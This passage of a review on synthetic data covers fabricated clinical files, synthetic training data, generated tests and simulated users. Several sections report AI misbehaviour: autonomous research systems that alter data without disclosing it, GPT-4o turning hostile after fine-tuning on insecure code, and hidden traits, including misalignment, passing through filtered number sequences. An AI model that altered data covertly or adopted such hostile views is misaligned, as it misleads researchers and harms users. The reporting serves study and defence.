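The missing correlation is to be expected in data made to show a difference between two groups, because the group averages can be exactly as requested even if each patient's first and second measurements are unrelated. The lack of correlation would mislead anyone who used the file for a different purpose, such as planning a trial that measures each patient's improvement. The variance of the improvement is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. If the real correlation were 0.5, a trial planned from the fake file would be twice as large as necessary.

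The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, whose author obtained the file from the Italian team, doubts that sight before and after such surgery should be highly correlated, and finds nothing clearly wrong with the other correlations. It criticizes the file for simpler flaws, including operations at weekends and a complete lack of missing values. It adds that a real clinical file would have helped. The main difficulty with checking relationships between variables is that the examiner has to know what they look like in real data.

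Many of the flaws were easy to remove. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o produce 12 files for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic checks on the files, 103 found signs of fabrication, such as correlations below 0.1 between the study variables. The researchers then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions, and only 14 of 304 checks on the 12 new files found any signs. Four of the new files passed as authentic.

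Tuning a file to pass such checks is another case of tuning to a list. The file can pass every test its maker anticipated and still have the wrong relationships elsewhere, as the hip fracture files did in September 2026 with newer models. Momosaki and colleagues could detect those errors only because they had 1,000 real patients for comparison, and journal editors rarely have such data.

Some older forensic methods are of little use when the whole dataset is invented. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, the average of 20 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.05. The test can catch an invented average, but an average calculated from invented patients always passes. The same review cites an audit in which the editors of *Anaesthesia* examined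 individual patient data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44%. Fabrication was a problem before language models could generate trial data, and access to individual records helped to reveal it.

According to *Scientific slop*, plausible data are now easy to generate, but verifying them is still slow and often requires raw files, instruments or biological samples, so journals can't rely mainly on detection after the fact. A researcher quoted in *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) points out that fake data can also skew meta-analyses.

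Data may be fabricated without a dishonest researcher. *The more you automate, the less you see* covers AI systems that do research on their own and sometimes replace or alter the intended data without clearly disclosing it. It introduces a classifier to detect this and similar failures from a system's workflow, because the system's finished paper often doesn't show them.

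## Synthetic data for training AI systems

Language models now write much of the text that other language models learn from. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, reports that the chip maker NVIDIA had models rephrase about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of written-out reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. In post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, Hugging Face's own SmolLM3 learned almost entirely from the output of other models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

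In AI training, the data set is a collection of texts, and the target analysis is usually a model's score on some test after training on them. The other analyses are everything else people will use the model for. A wrong correlation in a synthetic hospital file misleads the researcher who calculates it, but a side effect of training data stays in the model and can affect all its users.

### Filters and rewards

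In the simplest approach, a stronger model (the teacher) writes examples for a weaker one (the student), and the developer discards the bad ones. A filter can check whether an answer is correct or estimate how training on the example would change the target score. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (Ba, 2026) uses such estimates to choose worked solutions that help a small model with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Among the helpful solutions, the method favours those that add something the chosen data still lack, because an example's value can change as the set grows.

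Other systems also train a model used to generate the data. In *Optimsyn* (2026), a language model writes the criteria that a teacher follows to produce a question and answer, and its reward depends on how much that pair would help the target model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that rewrites web documents and earns rewards for good language, faithfulness to the source, and influence on a reference set. The reference set does not overlap with the final tests, so the generator cannot tune its output to them directly. The faithfulness reward also protects readers who care about the content rather than test scores.

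### Tuning text to any target

The most general method of this kind is the Dataset Policy Gradient, which Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, introduced. The objective is to find the generator π that maximises

E[Φ(A(D))], with D drawn from π

Here D is a synthetic data set, A(D) is the target model after training on D, and Φ is any score that changes smoothly with the model's weights. A direct search would need a full training run to obtain one reward for one data set. The method instead gives every text its own reward:

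1. The generator, a small Llama 3.2 model, receives English Wikipedia articles and rephrases them.
2. The target model trains on the rephrased texts. Text i has a weight wᵢ in the training loss, and all the weights equal 1.
3. The program calculates the score Φ of the trained model.
4. It then works backwards through the training to find how fast Φ would change if wᵢ rose slightly. This rate is the reward for text i.
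5. The generator learns to write more texts like those that earned more than other versions of the same article. The target model returns to its original weights, and the cycle starts again.

If φ stands for the weights of the model after training, the reward is

rᵢ = ∇Φ · ∂φ/∂wᵢ

The first factor is the direction in which the model must move to raise the score, and the second is the update that text i produces. An update perpendicular to the first direction does not affect the reward, however else it changes the model. Almost all of a text's possible side effects therefore leave the reward unchanged.

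In one experiment, the goal was to predict translated text from LAMBADA, a collection of story passages. The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first row gives the result before any extra training, the next two after training on 10 million tokens of rewrites, and the last after training on about 2,300 real passages. Neither the reward nor the training used the test passages.

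| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 |
| Untuned rewrites of Wikipedia | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 |
| Tuned rewrites of Wikipedia | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| Real LAMBADA passages | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

The tuned rewrites produced most of the improvement that real passages did. They also cut Spanish perplexity from 163 to 20 in a second version of Llama that was not used in the tuning.

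The generator's instructions included nothing about Spanish or stories. Yet by the end of the Spanish experiment, it rewrote an article about the Armenian politician Vardan Bostanjyan as a Spanish dialogue between invented characters, with nothing about his career. Anyone who reused these texts as paraphrased encyclopedia articles would at least notice the problem immediately.

The side effects are harder to see in another experiment, where the target was to draw the number 67 in a patch of 42 GPT-2 weights. The texts still read like ordinary rewrites of Wikipedia, even though training on them could produce the picture exactly. The same method made a scannable QR code in a larger patch. When the target was to shrink an entire weight matrix, however, the rewrites became gibberish.

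Thrush and colleagues report scores only for the targets, so readers can't tell from their work how the tuned texts affected the models' English or reasoning. They warn that an attacker could use the method to hide harmful effects in training data.

### Gains on some tests, losses on others

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, report side effects much more fully, because they scored each model on 12 tests. They used small language models to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They then trained models with 1.2 billion weights from scratch on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and chose the best recipe by its average score.

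The table shows results for the tutorial format. ARC consists of school science questions, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and PIQA and HellaSwag test everyday common sense. DCLM is a general collection of web text, and FineWeb-HQ contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational. The tutorials are rewrites of FineWeb-HQ pages.

| Training text | ARC | SQuAD | PIQA | HellaSwag | Average of 12 tests |
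|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM only | 15.3 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ only | 17.3 | 34.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Tutorials only | 20.6 | 33.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 12.3 |
| Half tutorials, half FineWeb-HQ | 21.3 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Half tutorials, half DCLM | 20.3 | 43.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

The standard mixture, with FineWeb-HQ, beats DCLM on average but loses on both common-sense tests. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the loss to the rewriting, which removes some of the variety of natural text. Rewriting does lower HellaSwag scores, since models trained on tutorials alone do worse than models trained on the pages the tutorials came from. But most of the gap was already present in the FineWeb-HQ pages, and it nearly disappears when DCLM makes up the other half of the mixture. The filter for educational pages is itself a form of tuning. Models trained on the pages the classifier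 rated lowest scored 3.9 on ARC and about 9 on HellaSwag, so selecting for science questions had already reduced common-sense performance to some extent before any rewriting.

Some of the gains may also be narrower than they look. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better training data from data whose format matches the tests, such as pages rewritten as questions and answers, which resemble a reading test. They checked for copied test questions and found slightly fewer in the rewritten text than in the original pages.

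Niklaus and colleagues' audit of the mathematics format shows that synthetic data tuned for one use can be poor for another. Models trained on SmolLM2's output got the best test scores, but only 57% of the equations in that output were right, and 23% of its mathematics problems contained no digits. Qwen 3 got 79% of its equations right and almost always included numbers, but models trained on its output scored lower. The researchers suggest that Qwen 3's texts were too uniform, since 7,619 of 10,000 began with the same word. They released 486 billion tokens of SmolLM2's rewrites as a public data set called FinePhrase. Its mathematics portion may help raise a model's average score, but it would be a bad source of arithmetic examples.

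Other experiments give conflicting results on how much synthetic text is safe. In FinePhrase's recipe, the average score beat DCLM's at every synthetic share from 10% to 90% and was highest between 60% and 80%. According to Niklaus and colleagues, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a share of about 30% made training considerably faster. But *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports losses of 20–22% at a 30% share on tasks that need long chains of reasoning, where errors compound, and smaller losses in reading comprehension. An average over many tests can hide such losses. The paper recommends a share of 10–15% for demanding reasoning tasks.

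Side effects can also be close to zero. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) studied models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and grouping. One synthetic data set generally helped with grouping, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two grouping tasks. Synthetic data had no significant effect on many other kinds of task.

If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, rare patterns disappear and the models lose diversity, which researchers call model collapse. A common view is that mixing in real data prevents this. Tutorials mixed with original FineWeb-HQ pages beat tutorials alone in every column of the table above, and *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also found that a mixture did better than either kind of data alone. But the FinePhrase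 experiments cover only one round of rewriting, so they don't test whether mixing works over many generations.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training data can also change behaviour that tests of the target skill don't measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse an effect that they first reported in 2025 as "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. In later experiments, the rate was as high as 50%.

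A control experiment used the same flawed code, but the user in each example requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the hostility came from combining an innocent request with a harmful answer, not from the code alone.

This is strong evidence that a narrow data set can alter a model far outside its subject, and a developer who tested only coding would have missed the change. It is weaker evidence about tuned data, because the examples were deliberately bad, whereas a developer who tunes data to a mathematics test normally wants correct solutions. The finding applies more directly to a reward that favours answers that score well but deceive the user.

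Human-written data can also cause this kind of damage. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on human-written or synthetic data and measured how harmful their answers became. In the condition with the clearest contrast, human data raised the two models' harmfulness scores by 1.93 and 0.90 points, while synthetic data raised them by 0.06 and 0.01 on average. The proposed explanation is that human text changed the models more and so undid more of their safety training. But data from small language models made the fine-tuned models much easier to manipulate into harmful answers, especially when it came from only a few models.

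### Traits that pass through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could have found the flaws in the code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that contain no visible trace of it. The main experiments in the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), follow the same steps:

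1. The researchers take a model and give a copy of it a trait, for example by instructing it to favour owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

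The share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The experiment also worked for other animals and for trees, and with computer code instead of numbers.

The researchers then used a teacher they had made hostile by training it on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. When the same teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter discarded any that were wrong or showed signs of hostility, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

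A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small step t. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs, on whatever inputs the training uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jt. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJt, and

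t · JᵀJt = ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. Real training takes many steps, so the calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which is consistent with the experiments, where students with a different base model did not reliably acquire the trait. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they probably began from the same weights.

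For someone who receives tuned data, the finding means that even a perfect inspection of the records may not be enough and that the generator's history matters. However, the researchers installed the traits deliberately, so the experiments don't show that tuning for a useful score creates harmful traits. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider favourite animals and trees simplistic traits and think the mechanism is unclear.

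The need for a shared base model limits the risk less than it seems to. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on text from four sources. The model improved most on its own output, less on text from a related model, and least on text from a different family of models. Developers who choose the data that most benefits the student may therefore generate it with the same model or a related one, and hidden traits also pass most easily between such models.

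### Models trained on invented tables

Some prediction models for tabular data are trained only on synthetic tables. Abdel-Azim and colleagues list creating artificial tasks for "in-context learning" among the uses of synthetic data. In this kind of learning, a model solves a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The best-known such model for tables is TabPFN. Its developers generated millions of tables from random causal rules, hid some of the outcomes and trained a network to fill them in. When a user gives the trained network a real table, it predicts the missing outcomes immediately. CausalPFN, which Tao and colleagues used to penalise and score their generator, was trained on synthetic tables in the same way to estimate treatment effects.

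Here the distribution of invented tasks takes the place of knowledge about the world. If p(t) is the share of invented tasks of type t, then a perfectly trained network that sees a table D predicts

q(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D) dt

This is the average prediction over all invented tasks, weighted by how well each fits the table. Suppose that the real risk of death after an operation is 0.1%. One network trained on tasks with every risk from 0% to 100%, and another only on tasks with risks from 20% to 80%. They would predict the following risks:

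| Real records in the table | Deaths among them | All risks in training | Only 20–80% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.2% | 20% |

More real records soon correct the estimate with the broad set of tasks, but even a million would not bring it below 20% with the narrow set, because none of its invented tasks had a lower risk.

TabPFN's invented tasks are far more varied than this, but the same reasoning applies to anything they leave out, such as patients who infect each other or a measurement whose meaning changes halfway through a file. A user can detect a poor prediction model by testing it on real rows held back from the table, but no such test exists for treatment effects. CausalPFN was trained on tasks in which the recorded characteristics explain who receives the treatment, so if doctors act on impressions they never write down, its estimate can look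 precise and be wrong.

### How developers check their data

In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) asked people who make synthetic data how they check it. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 19 developers of generative AI and 10 experts on responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. Most of the developers worked with text. The developers used synthetic data at nearly every stage of development, including for testing models.

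The most common check was to read some of the records, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". This can catch problems. One developer who wanted test prompts that reflected many social identities noticed that all the responses were about tacos, because a single example mentioning Mexican food had slipped into the instructions and overridden the rest. But reading is slow, different readers apply different standards, and no reader would have found the preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' number sequences.

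Few participants did more to validate their data. At least two had specialists examine it, and also generated small sets and measured how training on them affected the model's performance. Another treated outputs as high quality if the generating model's confidence in them was above 90%, and admitted that this was circular. Deadlines were part of the reason for the limited validation. One participant said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" and hoped to deal with any problems later.

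Participants also struggled to define good data, especially when they had no real data for comparison. Most wanted variety, and one team measured it by counting how many different examples the generator could produce, although that count could be high even if every example were about the same topic.

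## Synthetic data for testing AI systems and statistical methods

The developers whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed also used synthetic data to test their models. A developer who wants to know whether a system is good enough to release needs a test whose score matches the score in real use. A developer who wants to choose between systems only needs the test to rank them correctly. A synthetic test can do one of these and fail at the other, as with three invented systems:

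| System | Real test | Easy synthetic test | Close synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 77% |
| B | 76% | 91% | 79% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Average error | – | 15 points | 2 points |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The easy test ranks the systems correctly, but its scores would lead a developer to expect system A to fail one time in 20, when it actually fails one time in five. The close test's scores are nearly right, but they would lead the developer to pick B over A.

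An error that is the same for every system doesn't change their ranking. If the errors differ, the order of two systems is guaranteed to be correct only when each error is smaller than half the gap between their true scores. A and B are 4 points apart, so errors of 3 points in opposite directions reversed their order. Systems with similar scores are the hardest to rank, and developers are often choosing between them.

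### Test questions written by language models

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. The researchers refined their prompts over several rounds and kept only questions that one of them judged valid and that at least two of three paid annotators answered the same way. They then tested five models on both versions of each test. The CondaQA figures are the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly for all four variants of a passage. The DROP figures measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

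| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, but the ranking of the five models stayed the same. On CondaQA, Llama fell from first place to last. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 43 or 44 questions, which would give each one a standard error of about 7.5 points, so part of Llama's fall may be due to chance.

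A review of the questions would not have revealed the problem. Sixteen language researchers compared human-written and generated material without knowing which was which, and in five of six categories they preferred the generated version slightly more often. Gill and colleagues think the generated questions follow the guidelines more closely because they are simpler, and that human writers add variety that makes a test hard.

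Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, report much better agreement. They had language models write new multiple-choice questions about passages from 12 existing question sets, then gave the old and new questions to 13 models. With questions from five generating models mixed together, the rankings of the 13 models on the old and new questions had a correlation of 0.91, and the accuracies had a correlation of 0.74. They also imitated six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, with questions based on free textbooks, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.83.

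Three things may have made agreement easier here. The 13 models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1, and models that differ greatly are easy to rank. A language model had also rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, although the choice of rewriting model made little difference. Finally, the questions were multiple choice, and with open-ended questions the correlation between rankings was only 0.61. Agreement also depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy ones that nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation between accuracies fell to 0.28. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that very long questions give away part of the answer.

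### When the systems look up documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model searches a set of documents before answering. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared human and generated questions on four document collections. When only the search settings varied, such as the number of passages retrieved, the systems ranked mostly the same on both sets of questions, though they scored consistently higher on the generated ones. When the language model that wrote the answers varied, the two rankings differed substantially and were sometimes reversed, possibly because the style of the generated reference answers resembles some models' answers more than others'.

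Even search settings are not always safe to choose this way. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty with 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students supplied in a survey. The table shows how often the right page was among the top five results. Of the students' questions, it includes only the 165 that a single page could answer.

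| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The slowest method did better on the generated questions, but its advantage disappeared with real students. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversed ranking, but the gap between 52.7% and 54.5% is only three questions. The firmer finding is that developers relying on the generated questions would have accepted eight times the waiting time for no benefit. Generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions, so a keyword search had more to match. Students also asked about the same few pages so often that always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%.

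No single page answered the other 49% of the students' questions, for example because some required live data. Questions written from documents always have an answer, so the generated test could not check whether the chatbot declines when it should. However, the students' questions came from a survey, where people may write more briefly than in a real chat.

Test developers sometimes make sure that their synthetic data match real data on the measures they care about. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares 13 models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases of conflicting information. The differences on the two target measures were not significant. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, and scored 0.160 and 0.156 respectively for strictly following instructions. But faithfulness, which is how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved documents, was 0.827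 on the natural cases and 0.684 on the synthetic ones. Someone who reused the synthetic cases to measure faithfulness would overestimate how much the models invent on natural cases.

Using synthetic documents as well may introduce another distortion. *SHELF* (2026), a machine-written benchmark for bibliographic tasks, cites evidence that neural search systems rank model-written text well above equivalent human text, and warns that this may affect its own rankings by an unknown amount.

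### Tuning a test to a known ranking

Since the ranking is often what matters, a developer can tune a test until it reproduces a ranking that is already known. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, gave this job to AI agents. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 cheap tasks, and a program to grade them, that would rank models in the same way as an expensive benchmark. It could see the benchmark scores of seven models and revise its tasks until they fitted. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three that the agent had never seen. These are four of the five results for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs:

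| Agent that built the test | Pairs among the seven models in the right order | Pairs with an unseen model in the right order | Average error in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | 18.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | 22.2 points |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The test that ranked the seven models best did worst on the unseen ones. The 14% is 3 correct pairs out of 22, and every pair includes at least one of the same three unseen models, so underrating those three would be enough to produce this result.

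The test built by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest error in scores but ordered only 43% of all pairs correctly. Its scores varied less than half as much as the real ones. A test that gives similar models nearly the same score can be close to every true score and still be useless for choosing between them.

Some of the tuning also fitted random variation in the models' answers. The agent GLM-5.2 adjusted how its grading program weighted three kinds of check until the test ordered 75% of the visible pairs correctly. The test it finally submitted ordered only 55% of them correctly when the same seven models answered again.

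Making generated tests harder does not by itself make them better. *BenchBench* (2026) finds that language models whose tests contain more broken questions tend to write tests that separate strong models from weak ones less well (correlation about −0.62). Many of these tests look hard only because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. A model's skill at answering questions only moderately predicts its skill at writing them (rank correlation about 0.37).

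### Simulated users

Developers often use a language model to play the customer when they test a customer-service AI agent. τ-bench, a well-known test of this kind, gives the simulated customer a goal, such as returning an order, and counts the task as a success if the agent leaves the company's database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on all 165 tasks and kept the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models as customers, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

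The simulated customers were too easy to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong and tended to give their details at the start, whereas real customers waited for the agent to ask. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour gave success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow the task instructions.

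The researchers tried describing real customers' behavior in GPT-5 mini's prompt, but this did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the error in the agent's success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

The success measure is also flawed. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marks as failures to have succeeded, so even a perfect simulation would not make its scores match what customers think.

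In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%, and had people in four countries attempt them. The average for Americans was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but it hides a large difference between groups:

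| American participants | Success rate, all ages | Success rate, 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 33.4% |

The simulation gave almost exactly the right score for one group and overstated it by about 11 points for the other. There were only 22 older Black speakers, so the figure for that group is less certain. hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), a guide for practitioners, lists under-represented users and less common dialects among the cases where synthetic tests mislead.

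Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Part of this gap probably comes from how they sorted the tasks. They called a task hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, which would happen about a third of the time even if the agent's true success rate on the task were 20%. Sorting can't as easily explain the gap on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39% with people.

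Both studies kept the agent fixed while comparing customers. They show that simulated users distort an agent's score, but not whether testing with them would put several agents in the wrong order.

### Tabular models tested on synthetic records

The train-on-synthetic, test-on-real procedure needs real records, so someone who receives only a private synthetic file has to test on synthetic records too. The measured accuracy can then be too high or too low. In the hospital file, the rule that everyone under 65 recovers and nobody older does is right for 83% of patients. If a generator made recovery follow that rule exactly, a model trained and tested on its output would appear to be right every time. If privacy noise instead reversed a fifth of the recorded outcomes at random, a model could still learn the same rule but would appear to be right only 70% of the time. In both cases, the model's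 accuracy on real patients would be 83%.

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data*, found both kinds of error. They trained classifiers on synthetic versions of census data and COMPAS, a dataset on whether people charged with crimes reoffended, made by three private generators. For logistic regression, the table shows the AUROC on real data minus the AUROC on synthetic test data, so a negative number means the synthetic test was too optimistic.

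| Generator | Census, ε = 0.1 | Census, ε = 10 | COMPAS, ε = 0.1 | COMPAS, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| QUAIL with PATE-CTGAN | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.28 |
| QUAIL with DP-CTGAN | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.47 | −0.32 |

An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a drop of 0.47 from synthetic to real data means that the classifier scored at most 0.53 on real people, hardly better than guessing. A likely reason for the drop is that QUAIL combines a generator with a privately trained classifier. If that classifier supplies the outcomes in the synthetic data, a new model can score well there just by learning the classifier's rule.

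These errors can also lead to a wrong ranking. On COMPAS at ε = 10, a developer comparing PrivBayes with QUAIL and DP-CTGAN on synthetic test data would misjudge the difference between them by 0.40 in QUAIL's favour. Most of the classifiers also treated groups less equally on real data than on the synthetic test data.

Later comparisons of private generators, including the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, have tended to score classifiers on real records. This avoids the error that comes from testing on synthetic records but doesn't measure it, so there is still little evidence of how large that error is with newer generators such as AIM.

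### Statistical methods tested on invented outcomes

Statisticians also need to test their methods for estimating treatment effects. They often use semi-synthetic benchmarks, which combine the characteristics and treatments of real people with outcomes generated by a formula. The true effect for each person can then be calculated from the formula. The best-known example is the IHDP data on early care for children.

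Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why a neural network called TARNet beats a popular statistical method, the causal forest, by a wide margin on IHDP. Let s be a weighted sum of a child's characteristics. Leaving out a constant shift, the formula gives the child an average outcome of eˢ without treatment and s − ω with it, where ω is a constant. The treatment effect is therefore

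s − ω − eˢ

TARNet predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other. A causal forest estimates the effect directly, which is an advantage if the effect is simpler than the outcomes, but here the effect contains the same steep curve as the untreated outcome. The formula also uses the same sum s for both outcomes, which matches TARNet's assumption that the two share structure.

Curth and van der Schaar then added eˢ to the treated outcome, which leaves a simple effect of s − ω. Almost all the conclusions reversed. The causal forest was best throughout, direct methods did better than indirect ones, and neural networks lost their clear lead. The children and their treatments were the same in both versions, so the ranking depended on the invented formula.

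Researchers usually report the error averaged over 100 versions of IHDP with different random weights, which adds to the problem. The spread of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across these versions. Suppose one method has an error of 1 in 99 versions and 200 in the last, while another has an error of 2 in the same 99 versions and 50 in the last. The second method has the lower average error (2.48 against 2.99) although it is worse in 99 versions. In the actual benchmark, forests did better than neural networks where the effects varied little, but the few extreme versions dominated the average.

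The argument for simulated benchmarks is that only a simulation provides true individual effects to compare with the estimates, because nobody observes a real person both with and without the treatment. Curth and van der Schaar accept this, and note that a shared benchmark may also discourage researchers from creating data that favour their own method. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) compares estimation methods on a large scale and acknowledges that ways of judging them without the true effects face the same difficulties as the methods themselves.

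The defence is strongest for individual and subgroup effects, because a randomised trial provides an independent, though noisy, check on an average effect. The lack of real answers also does not justify relying on one formula, since a researcher can invent outcomes in many ways and report which methods do well under each. The organisers of a 2016 competition on the same problem created 77 different settings. IHDP's formula was one of several in the study that introduced it, and the study's author did not design it to resemble real outcomes.

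The same caution applies to the generators that Tao et al. and Amad et al. tested on IHDP. Their scores measure how well a generator reproduces an invented formula, and one that reproduces a steep exponential curve well may do less well on the effects of a real drug.

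## Checking, labelling and correcting tuned data

The safeguards available against a misleading synthetic file depend on a person's access to the real data. The file's maker can check any result against the original data. Some agencies will run a researcher's program on the real records without releasing them, and some researchers have a small real sample. Many users have only the file and its documentation.

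### Checks by the maker

The easiest check is an overall similarity score, which catches gross failures but can't show which relationship is wrong. The tuned CTGAN in the Ghent simulation scored 0.988 but had lost the effect of age on disease. Scores that compare many columns at once are more informative. Pilgram and El Emam name three that reflect classification performance particularly well, but they consider performance on the actual task most important.

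The maker can test that directly by running a named analysis on both files. Suppose the real data give a drug effect of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.50, and the synthetic data give 0.15, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.35. Pilgram and El Emam list four measures of replication:

| Measure | Question | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreement | Do both effects have the same direction and significance? | No |
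| Estimate agreement | Does the synthetic estimate lie inside the real interval? | Yes |
| Standardized difference | Could chance explain the gap between the estimates? | Yes |
| Interval overlap | What share of the intervals overlaps? | 62.5% |

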